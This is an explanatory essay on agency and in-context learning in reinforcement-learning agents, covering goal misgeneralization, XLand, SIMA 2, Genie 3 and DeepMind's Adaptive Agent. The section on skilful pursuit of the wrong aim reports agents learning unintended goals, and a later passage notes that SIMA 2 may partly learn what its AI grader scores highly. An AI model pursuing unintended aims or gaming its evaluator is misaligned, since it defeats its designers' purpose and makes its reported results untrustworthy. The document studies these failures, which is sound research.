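The Adaptive Agent gets its goal as an input, so it can pursue different goals in different episodes. Unlike the bandit network, it may have to discover how objects in its world affect one another. However, it doesn't have to work out what its goal is, and it can't adopt a goal that the input can't express. Neither system can examine the goal it has been given and reject it. People also have limited control over what they want, but a smoker can want to stop wanting cigarettes and sometimes succeeds.

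Expressing an aim as a reward also restricts what the aim can be. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the assumption that maximising a reward signal can represent every goal. Earlier work had shown that a reward can represent only preferences that satisfy five axioms. The first requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Somebody may have no common scale for a walk on the beach and a good breakfast, or for justice and happiness, but a reward function has to assign a number to each. A network that chose its own reward would still be limited to aims that a reward can represent.

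### Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim

Training can also instil an aim that the designers didn't intend, like the red-seeking in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a real example, in which an agent learns within the episode and the learning does harm. (The first author is the same Rohin Shah who dismissed the excitement over Botvinick's networks.)

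The agent moves around a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changes at random between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one, and it receives its past reward as an input. In training, the world sometimes contained a bot that visited the spheres in the right order but could disappear partway through. Reinforcement learning produced an agent that follows the bot, remembers the order, and continues alone once the bot has gone.

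The agent received no reward for following its partner. Its reward depended only on the spheres it visited itself, although a separate part of the training made it predict where the partner was.

For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and repeatedly lost reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made its result worse. Turning its camera image upside down had a much smaller effect, because the agent got stuck near the edge of the map.

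*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which first presented this agent, reports that the agent even repeats the wrong route after the demonstrator has left. Its memory is therefore working, but it could have stored either a path through the landscape or the order of the colours. To find out which, the paper suggests moving the spheres at the moment the demonstrator leaves.

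The failure makes sense because no partner in training had ever led the agent wrong, so nothing in outer training favored a policy that checks the partner against the reward. In terms of the causal criterion, the agent adapts to changes in the partner's route but not to a change in the results of following the partner. The natural remedy is to train with unreliable partners as well, just as a controller needs to be trained on reversed heaters.

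A simpler experiment shows that a remedy of this kind can work. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small grid while monsters chased them. Shields protected against the monsters but earned no reward. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and so missed apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which were long enough for them to experience a grid without monsters, didn't do this.

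An unintended aim can also come from the context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asks for their values and then works out a sum. The model handled one or three unknowns well. When there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?", even though the instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question.

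These experiments use "aim" in a weak sense. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whatever is going on inside. A thermostat has a goal in that sense, but Barandiaran and colleagues would not count such a goal as the system's own norm. The researchers designed many of the examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is, although the sphere-visiting agent's behaviour was unplanned. The experiments do show that an agent can learn well within an episode while what it learns works against the purpose of its training.

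### Learning that never stops

Another possible shortcoming of these policies is that their learning ends. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues criticise the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution, as when a Go program trains until it plays well enough and can then stop learning. They want researchers to also study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and there may be no final solution. Outer training in meta-RL is a search for a solution, since it ends when the researchers freeze the weights. It is harder to say whether the inner learner also stops.

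Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a precise way to ask. They define an agent as any function $\lambda$ from a history $h$ of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. They then choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and describe the original agent as switching between them:

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

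The learning rule $\sigma$ selects a base agent according to the history so far, and that base agent selects the action. The agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single base agent in every possible continuation. An agent that never stops learning is a continual learner. A problem is a continual RL problem if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

Suppose the bandit with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 runs forever. The basis contains one agent that always pulls left and one that always pulls right. The player pulls the arm favoured by the tally of evidence and, when the tally is zero, stays with its last arm. However large the tally grows, a long enough run of bad luck could reverse it, so by the strict definition the player never stops learning. In practice it almost certainly settles on one arm. Once the tally favours the good arm by 5,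 its chance of ever returning to zero is $(1/9)^5$, or about 1 in 59,000. Abel and colleagues mention variants of their definition that ignore sufficiently improbable histories, and by such a variant the player does stop learning.

It stops because there is nothing left to learn. If the good arm kept changing, a suitable policy would have to keep tracking it indefinitely. A heating controller installed in a new house every week would go on adjusting for as long as it was in use, with the same frozen weights.

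The short life of in-context adaptation may not count against a network's being an agent. Researchers chose to clear the network's memory at the end of each episode, and they could let it persist. That wouldn't be enough by itself, since Duan and colleagues' maze network stopped improving once it had run for as many trials as in training. To learn for longer, a network needs training that rewards longer learning and somewhere to store what it learns. These are practical limits. People with severe amnesia also lose what they learn within minutes, and we still consider them agents.

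The definition also doesn't require an agent to keep learning. Abel and colleagues call every policy that maps histories to actions an agent, including a thermostat. Their work distinguishes kinds of learning but does not address agency itself. *Three Dogmas* points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for such a model in evolution and in theories of how life began, which leads back towards the biological criteria.

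Learning continually doesn't guarantee a sensible aim either. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The environment never reset, and the agent's weights kept changing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it chopped them all down and had no chance to correct the mistake.

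### Agency relative to a frame

We chose the basis in the bandit example, and a different choice can change whether an agent counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as switching between members of a basis that doesn't contain the agent itself, and that infinitely many such bases exist for each agent. If the basis consists of "heater always on" and "heater always off", an ordinary thermostat switches between the two all winter and so counts as a continual learner. If the basis instead contains every rule that depends only on the present temperature, a thermostat with a single switching point is already one of those rules and has nothing to learn.

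A wall thermostat with a gap between its switching points follows the rule "on below 71°F" while the room warms and "on below 69°F" while the room cools. By the second basis, it too never stops learning. We get the answer most people would expect only if we choose the basis with the question in mind, for example an ordinary thermostat and the same thermostat with its output reversed. The ordinary thermostat then never switches rules, while the adaptive thermostat with crossed wires switches once, after its first mistake.

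Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from learning to agency as a whole. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment that the system doesn't determine, and they call the set of such commitments a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that as its goal, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Deciding which of these goals are meaningful requires a further principle.

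Judging whether a system is adaptive requires a commitment about which changes in behaviour count. Abel and colleagues treat the choice of boundary around the system as a separate commitment, but that choice can also change whether the system counts as adaptive. Suppose a system is adaptive if its response to the same input changes with experience. If the boundary encloses a recurrent network and its memory, the system is adaptive, because it may respond differently to the same camera image in a later trial. If the boundary encloses only the weights, the memory becomes part of the input, like a notebook that the network reads at every step. The system then isn't adaptive, because it always responds to the same image and memory contents with the same probabilities.

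The second boundary is quite natural for language models, because the surrounding software can store the context on a different machine from the weights. A much wider boundary that includes outer training makes even a policy without memory part of an adaptive system, and Kenton and colleagues treat such a policy this way.

There can still be a fact of the matter when the answer depends on the choice of basis. If a passenger walks at 5 km/h relative to the carriage towards the front of a train travelling at 200 km/h, they move at 205 km/h relative to the ground, and both speeds are real. Abel and colleagues' definitions work the same way, since once the basis is fixed, an agent either stops switching at some point or never does.

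Barandiaran and colleagues argue against leaving the boundary to an observer. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on without end. They conclude that a real agent must draw its own boundary, as a bacterium does by building its membrane. The argument works against the view that observers create agents. It has less force against the 2025 paper, which only requires people to state the frame they are using, much as someone measuring speed has to state what it is relative to.

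Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues leave the choice open, but they mention predictive power as a possible guide, following Dennett. By that standard, there is a good case for putting a network's memory inside the boundary when the question is whether it learns within an episode. Anyone who leaves the memory outside needs a report of its contents at every step to predict what the network will do, and those contents are where the learning shows up. (The paper presents its thesis as a philosophical argument and doesn't offer a formal proof.)

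### A minimum for agents

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI assistants, sets out one such set of criteria. It says an agent needs five elements. Perception identifies the situation, and intent holds the system's commitments. Affective-conative inference, the paper's term for judging what matters here and now, weighs the situation against those commitments. Constraint limits what the system may do, and feedback revises the other elements in light of results. A system that completely lacks any of these isn't an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency comes in degrees.

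The paper's account of cybernetics suggests why a thermostat falls below this minimum. Feedback explains how a system keeps to a target, but not which of several possible targets should count at the moment or whether the system should act at all. Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that notices a fault at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant has to decide which of these justify interrupting the user and which can wait. Normally the fault comes first, but a message that a child is on the way to hospital would change the order.

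A network trained on bandit tasks never faces a decision like that, because it must pull an arm at every step and only reward is at stake. It has perception and feedback, but it is hard to identify anything in it that corresponds to judging what matters.

Unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, Ferreira doesn't require an agent's goals to come from within. An agent whose goals originally came from outside still counts as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable authority over what it does on their behalf. The paper's example is a game-playing agent trained by self-play. Like the bandit network, this agent has a single aim and never has to decide whether to play. If choosing between moves is enough for it to qualify, a network that gives up a sure payout to pull an informative arm may qualify too. Each element need only be present in part, so whether the bandit network is an agent depends on how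 small a part is enough.

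## Training in generated 3D worlds

The bandit and two-step networks trained on such narrow families of tasks that a short rule can account for most of what they did. A policy trained on a narrow family can also improve within an episode by doing little more than selecting a stored rule. Suppose a manufacturer trains a heating controller in just four kinds of house. The network can store a switching rule for each kind in its weights, identify the kind of house from the first few readings, and then apply the matching rule. It adapts in context by the definition used here, but it amounts to four thermostats and a selector. With billions of kinds of house, no network could store a separate rule for each.

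Broad training therefore makes it much less plausible that an agent is only recalling stored answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns within the episode. It might instead produce skills so general that the agent has little to learn in a new task, just as an experienced driver can follow an unfamiliar road on the first attempt.

### How XLand makes a task

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on a far larger family of tasks than the bandits and mazes of 2016. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) introduced XLand, a space of simulated 3D games. Each task combines a world, a goal for every player, and the policies of the other players.

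A program builds each world by laying floor tiles and ramps on a grid, following rules about which pieces may touch. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The program then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours and adds up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a rival for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

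Random layouts are often easy to cross, so the researchers evolved harder ones, starting with a single open room and repeatedly making small changes to existing worlds. An agent whose only goal was to find a particular object tried each new world 100 times, and the program kept the world if the agent succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of its attempts. As the agent improved, simple worlds no longer met this test, and the collection filled with worlds that had forked paths, narrow ledges and hidden objects.

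Goals are true-or-false conditions on the state of the world. The building blocks are relations such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor", and their negations. A goal can offer several options, each with several conditions that must hold together. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The reward in state $s$ is

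$$r(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every condition of an option holds, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. A player earns this reward at each of the 900 steps of a game, which takes two minutes in real time, so no score can exceed 900.

Familiar games fit this format. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. With about 200 basic conditions and up to three options of three conditions each, the format allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games.

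No network could store an answer for each of these goals. But they all draw on the same 200 or so conditions, and a policy that can reach, hold, place and watch things can combine those skills. The network's design encourages this. It processes each option of a goal separately, estimates the reward for pursuing it, and can shift its attention to the most promising one.

The agent receives a camera image, a signal about the forces on anything it is holding, and its own goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward. The bandit networks' performance fell to chance without the reward input, but an XLand agent can do without it because it knows its goal and can usually see whether the goal is met.

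### Choosing tasks as the agent improves

An untrained agent would learn nothing from most randomly drawn tasks because it would never earn any reward, and many tasks would later become too easy. The program therefore tests each proposed task before training on it, running the current agent ten times and a random policy ten times. Under the example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, a task qualifies only if the random policy averages less than 5 points, the agent beats it by at least 2 points in all ten attempts, and the agent never scores above 450.

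The best thresholds change during training, so the researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own settings. When one agent was at least as good as another on every measure and better on some, a copy with the same weights and slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker one.

They repeated the whole procedure for five generations. New networks learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joined the pool of opponents and partners. In the first two generations, agents earned reward whenever their goal changed from false to true or from true to false. For example, an agent that had just put a sphere on the red floor would next earn reward for taking it off. This got the agents to handle objects. Under the ordinary reward, which later generations used, an agent that can't see its score risks undoing a goal it has already met whenever it moves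 something.

In a set-up like the third generation's, removing task selection cut the score on the weakest tenth of tasks by about 65 per cent. Agents trained from scratch without task selection or the reward for changes learned nothing useful.

Stooke and colleagues describe a process in which "the agent never stops learning". The phrase refers to outer training, which keeps changing the weights as the tasks change. They froze the weights during the main tests, as in RL².

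### Measuring progress across unlike tasks

A score of 200 may be excellent in one XLand game and poor in another, so a plain average of raw scores would mean little. For each game, Stooke and colleagues estimated the best score that a mixture of existing agents could secure against the least helpful co-players, and divided the new agent's score by it. If the estimate is 300 in one game and 60 in another, an agent that scores 240 in the first and 48 in the second gets 80 per cent in both.

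They then ranked the results from worst to best and compared agents along the lower half of the ranking. An agent counted as better only if it did at least as well at every point and better at one or more. This stops an agent from making up for total failure in some games by excelling in others. They also reported participation, the share of tasks in which the agent earned any reward.

The test set had 11,746 tasks, and the researchers kept similar worlds and games out of training. After two generations, the best agent participated in 91 per cent of the tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23 per cent. By the fifth generation, participation had reached 95 per cent, the 10th-percentile score 82 per cent and the median 112 per cent. Scores were measured against older agents, so a median above 100 per cent means the agent usually beat them, but not that it played perfectly.

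Nearly all the tasks in which the agent never scored were impossible even for a person, such as making an uncooperative opponent pick something up. The remaining one was impossible because of a fault in the physics simulation. However, participation is easy to achieve, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65 per cent of what any policy could achieve. It had never faced the combination of goals in hide and seek, but it had played games in which its own goal was to see the other player while that player pursued some other goal.

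The scale of training makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for these results. According to DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. That is about 65 games per task if every game ran to full length. Even if a network memorised some of those tasks, it would need more general skills to do well in worlds and games that differ from all of them.

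### Three cubes and a ramp

The behaviour that Stooke and colleagues describe as experimentation comes closest to learning within an episode. In one test, an agent in an open room must place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which it can do by lining them up with purple in the middle. The agent first pushes all three together, leaving black and yellow too close. After about ten seconds it looks at the cubes and starts moving them around, and it repeats this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it happens on an arrangement that works, looks again, and stops.

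The agent can't see its reward, so it has to recognise success from the image. Its internal activity suggests that it does, since the researchers could use a simplified map of that activity to tell, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

But an agent that followed the rule "keep rearranging the cubes until the goal looks true" would behave the same way and, like Ashby's homeostat, would need no record of what had failed. A second trial with the same cubes, with the agent's memory kept, would help to show whether it had learned anything from the first, because an agent that had learned should form the line sooner. In XLand, however, each episode was a single trial.

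Another test puts a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a setup that never occurred in training. In one run, the agent throws objects around until a slab lands against the upper floor, then freezes the slab with its gadget and walks up. This looks like tool invention, but the agent could also have done it by throwing things whenever it was stuck and recognising a ramp when one appeared. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently.

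Another experiment gives indirect evidence about memory. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent one goal for a minute, then switched to another for a normal two-minute game. For comparison, they also ran a version in which they erased the agent's memory at the switch. The two versions scored almost the same, so the change of goal didn't seem to confuse the agent, which is what the researchers were testing. But the agent that kept its memory could also draw on a minute of exploring the world, and this gave it no clear advantage. The goals had only one condition each, so knowing the layout may not have helped much, but the result still gives no sign that the agent was good at learning about its surroundings.

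### What the agents could not find out

Some of the agents' failures reflect assumptions they learned in training. In one hand-written task, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and anything that falls in can't get out. The agents fell in, having trained only in worlds where they could escape from wherever they landed, so they hadn't learned to check whether they could get out. They also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row to climb more than one floor.

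The most telling failure is in a task where the agent must get its co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player follows the agent around, so the agent could succeed by walking to that floor. But it doesn't know the co-player's goal, so it would have to move, notice that the co-player follows, and use that fact. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent doesn't experiment with the co-player's behaviour. This is the reversed-heater problem with a co-player in place of the heater, and the frozen policy fails it.

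The agents responded to who they were playing with. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, the researchers paired 13 saved versions of the agent from different stages of training. Later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated early versions more often. The agent might have been learning during the game how capable its partner was, but it might equally have been reacting from moment to moment, since cooperation only works if the partner does its share.

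The researchers then let the weights change again for 100 million steps on single hand-written tasks, and the agent learned to solve the following task by leading its co-player to the right floor. Across the tasks they tried, the frozen agent scored 39 per cent of the maximum 900, the retrained agent 77 per cent, and a new agent trained for the same number of steps 9 per cent. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing, but it covered some 111,000 full-length games, or about five months of continuous play in real time. Broad training had made further weight changes much more productive, which is a different benefit from being able to learn the task within one episode.

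XLand in 2021 therefore measured mainly first-attempt performance. The agent knew the goal, the physics never changed, and each game ended after two minutes. The agent lacked some information, such as the layout of the world and the other players' intentions, but much of the score depended on skills already in the weights. The experiments did not settle whether the same kind of training could produce a policy that improves over repeated attempts. DeepMind's later XLand 2.0 addressed this by hiding some of the rules and repeating the task.

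### SIMA 2 and Genie 3

DeepMind's more recent work on agents in 3D worlds begins with a language model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) trained a small version of Google's Gemini to play commercial video games from the screen, with keyboard and mouse commands. Most of the training data were recordings of people playing, and reinforcement learning followed. Before learning from gameplay, the small model succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of tasks across the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent, so Gemini's general knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

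SIMA 2 can do a fair amount in games it has never played. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. In the adventure game *The Gunk*, it had to use an unfamiliar suction device, and it inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it should keep the mouse button pressed. A policy without Gemini's language ability would probably have had to learn this by trying buttons.

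To compare the agent with people, the SIMA Team recruited players who were new to Minecraft and to *ASKA*, a Viking survival game. On a sample of tasks, these players succeeded about 19 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 32 per cent in *ASKA*. The team could use only first attempts, because players had learned how the game worked after two or three tasks.

SIMA 2 instead improves in a new game by training on its own attempts. One Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the cycle. SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience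 in the game.

The same Gemini marker scored the agent in training and in these results, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning what this marker scores highly. A separate test suggests that this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When researchers told the agent step by step how to progress through *ASKA*, the retrained version built a shelter within an hour, which the original hadn't managed.

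This improvement comes from new weights. Outer training continues in the new game without human demonstrations, and Gemini replaces the hand-written reward. Google DeepMind (2025) says that one version's experience can also help train the next, much as each XLand generation learned from the one before. SIMA 2's memory holds recent images and text, but the SIMA Team keeps it short so that the agent can react quickly. In a variant of the system, Gemini Pro gives SIMA 2 instructions and writes itself a summary to read at the next step. The summary keeps information for longer without changing any weights, but the self-improvement experiments don't test whether it helps the agent master a new game.

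XLand's program assembled its worlds from a fixed kit of tiles and objects. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a neural network that instead generates a world from a written prompt and lets a user move through it in real time, at 24 frames per second. Google's *Project Genie* has since let paying subscribers in the United States make and explore such worlds.

The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on the agent's own scored attempts at tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes held out of this training. These gains, too, came from updating the agent's weights.

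These generated worlds pose a problem for training an inner learner, because remembering where something is helps only if it is still there later. XLand's simulator kept track of every object, but Genie 3 generates each frame from the previous ones. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that the model draws on up to a minute of earlier detail. Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, which is long enough to search for a lollipop but leaves little time for a series of trials in which the agent could use what it learned in the first.

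## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In January 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained AdA in worlds that stay the same from one trial to the next and contain hidden information worth discovering. With its weights frozen, AdA gets better at unfamiliar 3D tasks within minutes. Its largest version had 533 million parameters, and as far as the team knew, nobody had trained a larger model from scratch with reinforcement learning.

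### Rules the agent has to discover

AdA's tasks come from XLand 2.0, which keeps the landscapes, movable objects and stated goals of the 2021 version and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition comes true, the sphere and the cube vanish and the new objects appear. The same pair might turn into a purple pyramid in one task, turn into a useless wall in another, and stay unchanged in a third.

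A program builds each task backwards from its goal. If the goal is to hold a purple pyramid, the program adds a rule that produces one, and often further rules that produce the ingredients, in a chain of up to four. It puts only the first ingredients in the world, along with up to ten distractor objects. It then adds dead-end rules, which consume objects and produce only distractors. Triggering one can make the goal unreachable until the trial resets, so bringing everything together to see what happens is a bad strategy. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, the system can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

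The program also sets how much of the rules the agent can see. It may hide a whole rule, so that the agent sees only that the rule exists. It may hide one object wherever that object occurs in the rules. Or it may hide the relation in a condition, so that the agent sees that the sphere and the cube matter, but not whether they have to touch, be near each other, or have a clear line between them.

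In the two-step task, each action always had the same likely effects, so outer training could write those effects into the weights. It can't do that in XLand 2.0, where the effect of putting two objects together changes from task to task. A frozen policy that succeeds despite these changes passes a much broader version of the reversed-heater test. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, that counts in favour of a change of kind.

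### Memory and outer training

A training episode consists of one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Between trials, the simulator returns everything to its starting position, but the agent faces a random direction and keeps its memory. The agent acts 7.5 times a second, so a 40-second trial has 300 steps. At each step it receives a camera image of 72 by 96 pixels, its goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and the number of trials left. Unlike the 2021 agents, it also receives its last reward.

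AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a Transformer that saves the results of its earlier computations and can use them at every step. Each of its six layers saves results from the last 300 steps. These results contain information from earlier steps in the layer below, so the network can in theory use information from 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps back, or six full-length trials.

This design doesn't require AdA to keep a belief state. Hoppmann and Scholz classify AdA as a version of VariBAD, a method that trains part of a network to represent uncertainty about the task. However, the AdA paper describes memory-based training in the style of RL² and doesn't mention such a part. If AdA's memory holds something like a belief about the hidden rules, it learned to do so because that helped it earn reward in training.

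The outer training algorithm, Muesli, improves the network's choices and also trains it to make forecasts. From each step $t$, one part of the network predicts the rewards, the expected return and the action probabilities up to four steps ahead. For the rewards, training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L}_r^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat r_i^{\,t} - r_{t+i}\right)^2$$

where $\hat r_i^{\,t}$ is the forecast made at step $t$ for $i$ steps later, and $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that followed. To forecast what happens when two objects meet, the network needs information about the rules, which gives it another reason to store such information. When AdA acts, however, it draws its next move directly from its current action probabilities and doesn't search through forecasts. This part of the design is therefore no evidence that it plans.

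### Choosing tasks and copying a teacher

Most random XLand tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from, so the team tried two methods of selecting them. One, no-op filtering, extends the 2021 test of each proposed task and compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. The program accepts a task if the agent's results differ from that policy's and vary from run to run, and if the agent earns reward for 40 per cent of the trial in no more than five of ten runs.

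The second method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks from which the agent seems to have most left to learn. It judges this by how much the agent's own estimates jump:

$$\delta_t = \left|\, r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \,\right|$$

Here $V_t$ is the return that the network predicts from step $t$ onwards. If it predicts 60 points, receives no reward and a moment later predicts only 40, the error is about 20. A new task replaces the task with the lowest average error in the archive if its own average error is higher.

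The team counted only the errors in the last trial of each episode. An agent still learning the rules will make large errors in early trials even if it is doing everything right. Large errors in the last trial suggest that it has failed to learn something it could have learned. Selecting tasks by these last-trial errors therefore favours those on which the inner learner still falls short.

AdA also learned from a teacher, a smaller network with 23 million Transformer parameters that the team had first trained for 25 billion steps. During the first 4 billion steps of AdA's own training, an additional penalty pulled its action probabilities towards the teacher's in the same situations, a method called distillation. The one-player version of AdA had 169 million Transformer parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps a second. Training both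 networks took about five weeks in total on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and AdA was still improving when training ended.

### From experiment to refinement

In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the team's hand-written test tasks, the agent must hold a black cube in a world that starts without one. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects turns into the cube and another pair destroys objects that the agent needs. The agent can drop off ledges but not climb back up, and it can see only a little of its surroundings at a time.

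In the first trial or two, AdA brings different objects together. Sometimes it makes the cube, and sometimes it triggers the wrong rule and can no longer make the cube in that trial. Once it has found the right pair, it collects those objects in later trials and takes more efficient routes, so it holds the cube for longer. In the last of eight trials, its reward is close to that of a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

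The team calls the early phase "hypothesis-driven exploration". One could also say, more plainly, that AdA tries a combination, stores the result, avoids what failed and repeats what worked. Either way, memory matters here in a way that the single trials of 2021 couldn't show. An agent that shuffled objects at random in Wrong Pair Disappears would take as long in the eighth trial as in the first. AdA's better routes also depend on facts about a landscape it had never seen before the episode, so those facts can't have been in its weights.

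Other hand-written tasks make it impossible to succeed reliably on the first attempt. In one, picking up the right sphere out of three creates the goal object, but the player has only ten seconds and can reach just one sphere per trial. On the first trial, nobody can do better than one chance in three. A player who remembers which sphere failed has a chance of

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

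on the second trial and is certain to succeed on the third. A player without memory stays at one in three.

The four "same signature" tasks have the same world, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one, the player must bring together two objects of matching colour. In another, it must trigger all three rules in turn, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. A policy that responded only to its current observation would have to begin all four the same way and could never learn from a dead end.

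### Scores over repeated trials

For the main test, the team used the program that generated the training tasks to make 1,000 more, with new landscapes and new combinations of goal and rules. Some tasks offer much more reward than others, so the team divided AdA's reward on each task by an estimate of what unlimited practice would achieve. The estimate was the best final-trial reward earned by a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks. If the copy's best was 200 and AdA earned 150 in its final trial, AdA's score would be 0.75.

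The test episodes had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, and the team scored only the last trial of each. On more than 80 per cent of the tasks, AdA's score rose with the number of trials. The second trial brought the largest gain, and smaller gains continued up to 13 trials, although AdA had never trained with more than six trials per episode.

The team checked whether training on long episodes had made AdA worse at first attempts, perhaps because it had learned to wander around gathering information. If so, its rising score might only show it catching up to the level at which an ordinary agent starts. For comparison, they trained a baseline agent on single trials only. The baseline could earn reward only on its first attempt, so its score shows how far general skill can take an agent in an unfamiliar task. AdA matched that score in one-trial episodes.

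This comparison answers the main doubt about the 2021 agents, whose scores might have depended almost entirely on skills already in their weights. AdA has such skills too, but its score then rises above the level they support, even though its weights don't change. This favours the view that learning within an episode adds something a skilled but fixed set of responses lacks. Shah's version of the deflationary view predicts the same improvement, so the result doesn't refute it.

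Another result fits the deflationary view better. AdA's input includes the number of trials remaining, so it could in principle give up reward in the first trial to learn more for later ones. If it did, its first-trial score should be lower in an eight-trial episode than in a one-trial episode, but the team found the two scores almost identical across the whole range of tasks. Wang and colleagues' network did give up reward to learn in the eleven-armed bandit, as a dual controller would. AdA seems closer to the adaptive thermostat, which learns while pursuing its target.

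The team gives two possible reasons. Pursuing the goal immediately may be the best policy in these tasks, since an agent learns about the rules while trying to make the goal object. Alternatively, training may have discouraged sacrificing early rewards, because rewards from all trials counted and the discount factor gave later ones less weight.

### Two agents and a wall

The team trained a second version of AdA on a mixture of one-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players have the same goal. It trained alongside earlier versions of itself and a policy that moved at random. When tested with a copy of itself, this version improved over trials on almost 90 per cent of held-out tasks.

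In one hand-written task, a wall separates two copies of the agent, which have to pass three objects over it in a particular order. When given only a few trials, they explore, sometimes together and sometimes separately, but when given more, they begin to divide the work consistently. Training had rewarded them for reaching their shared goal, but never specifically for dividing the work.

To measure the benefit of cooperation, the team chose 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of AdA scored far higher than AdA did with a partner that moved at random, and the team concludes that the copies were sharing the work. Some of the gap could instead come from the random partner knocking objects away or triggering a dead-end rule. Because the other player in the AdA pair was a copy with the same goal, the experiment doesn't test whether AdA could work out how an unfamiliar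 co-player behaves, which the 2021 agents failed to do.

### The comparison with people

The claim of a "human timescale" is based on an experiment with 100 people and the 30 hand-written one-player tasks. The participants first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Because people remember earlier episodes, each participant attempted each task only once, in an episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials. The order of tasks varied between participants. After technical failures, an average of 19.3 results remained for each combination of task and number of trials.

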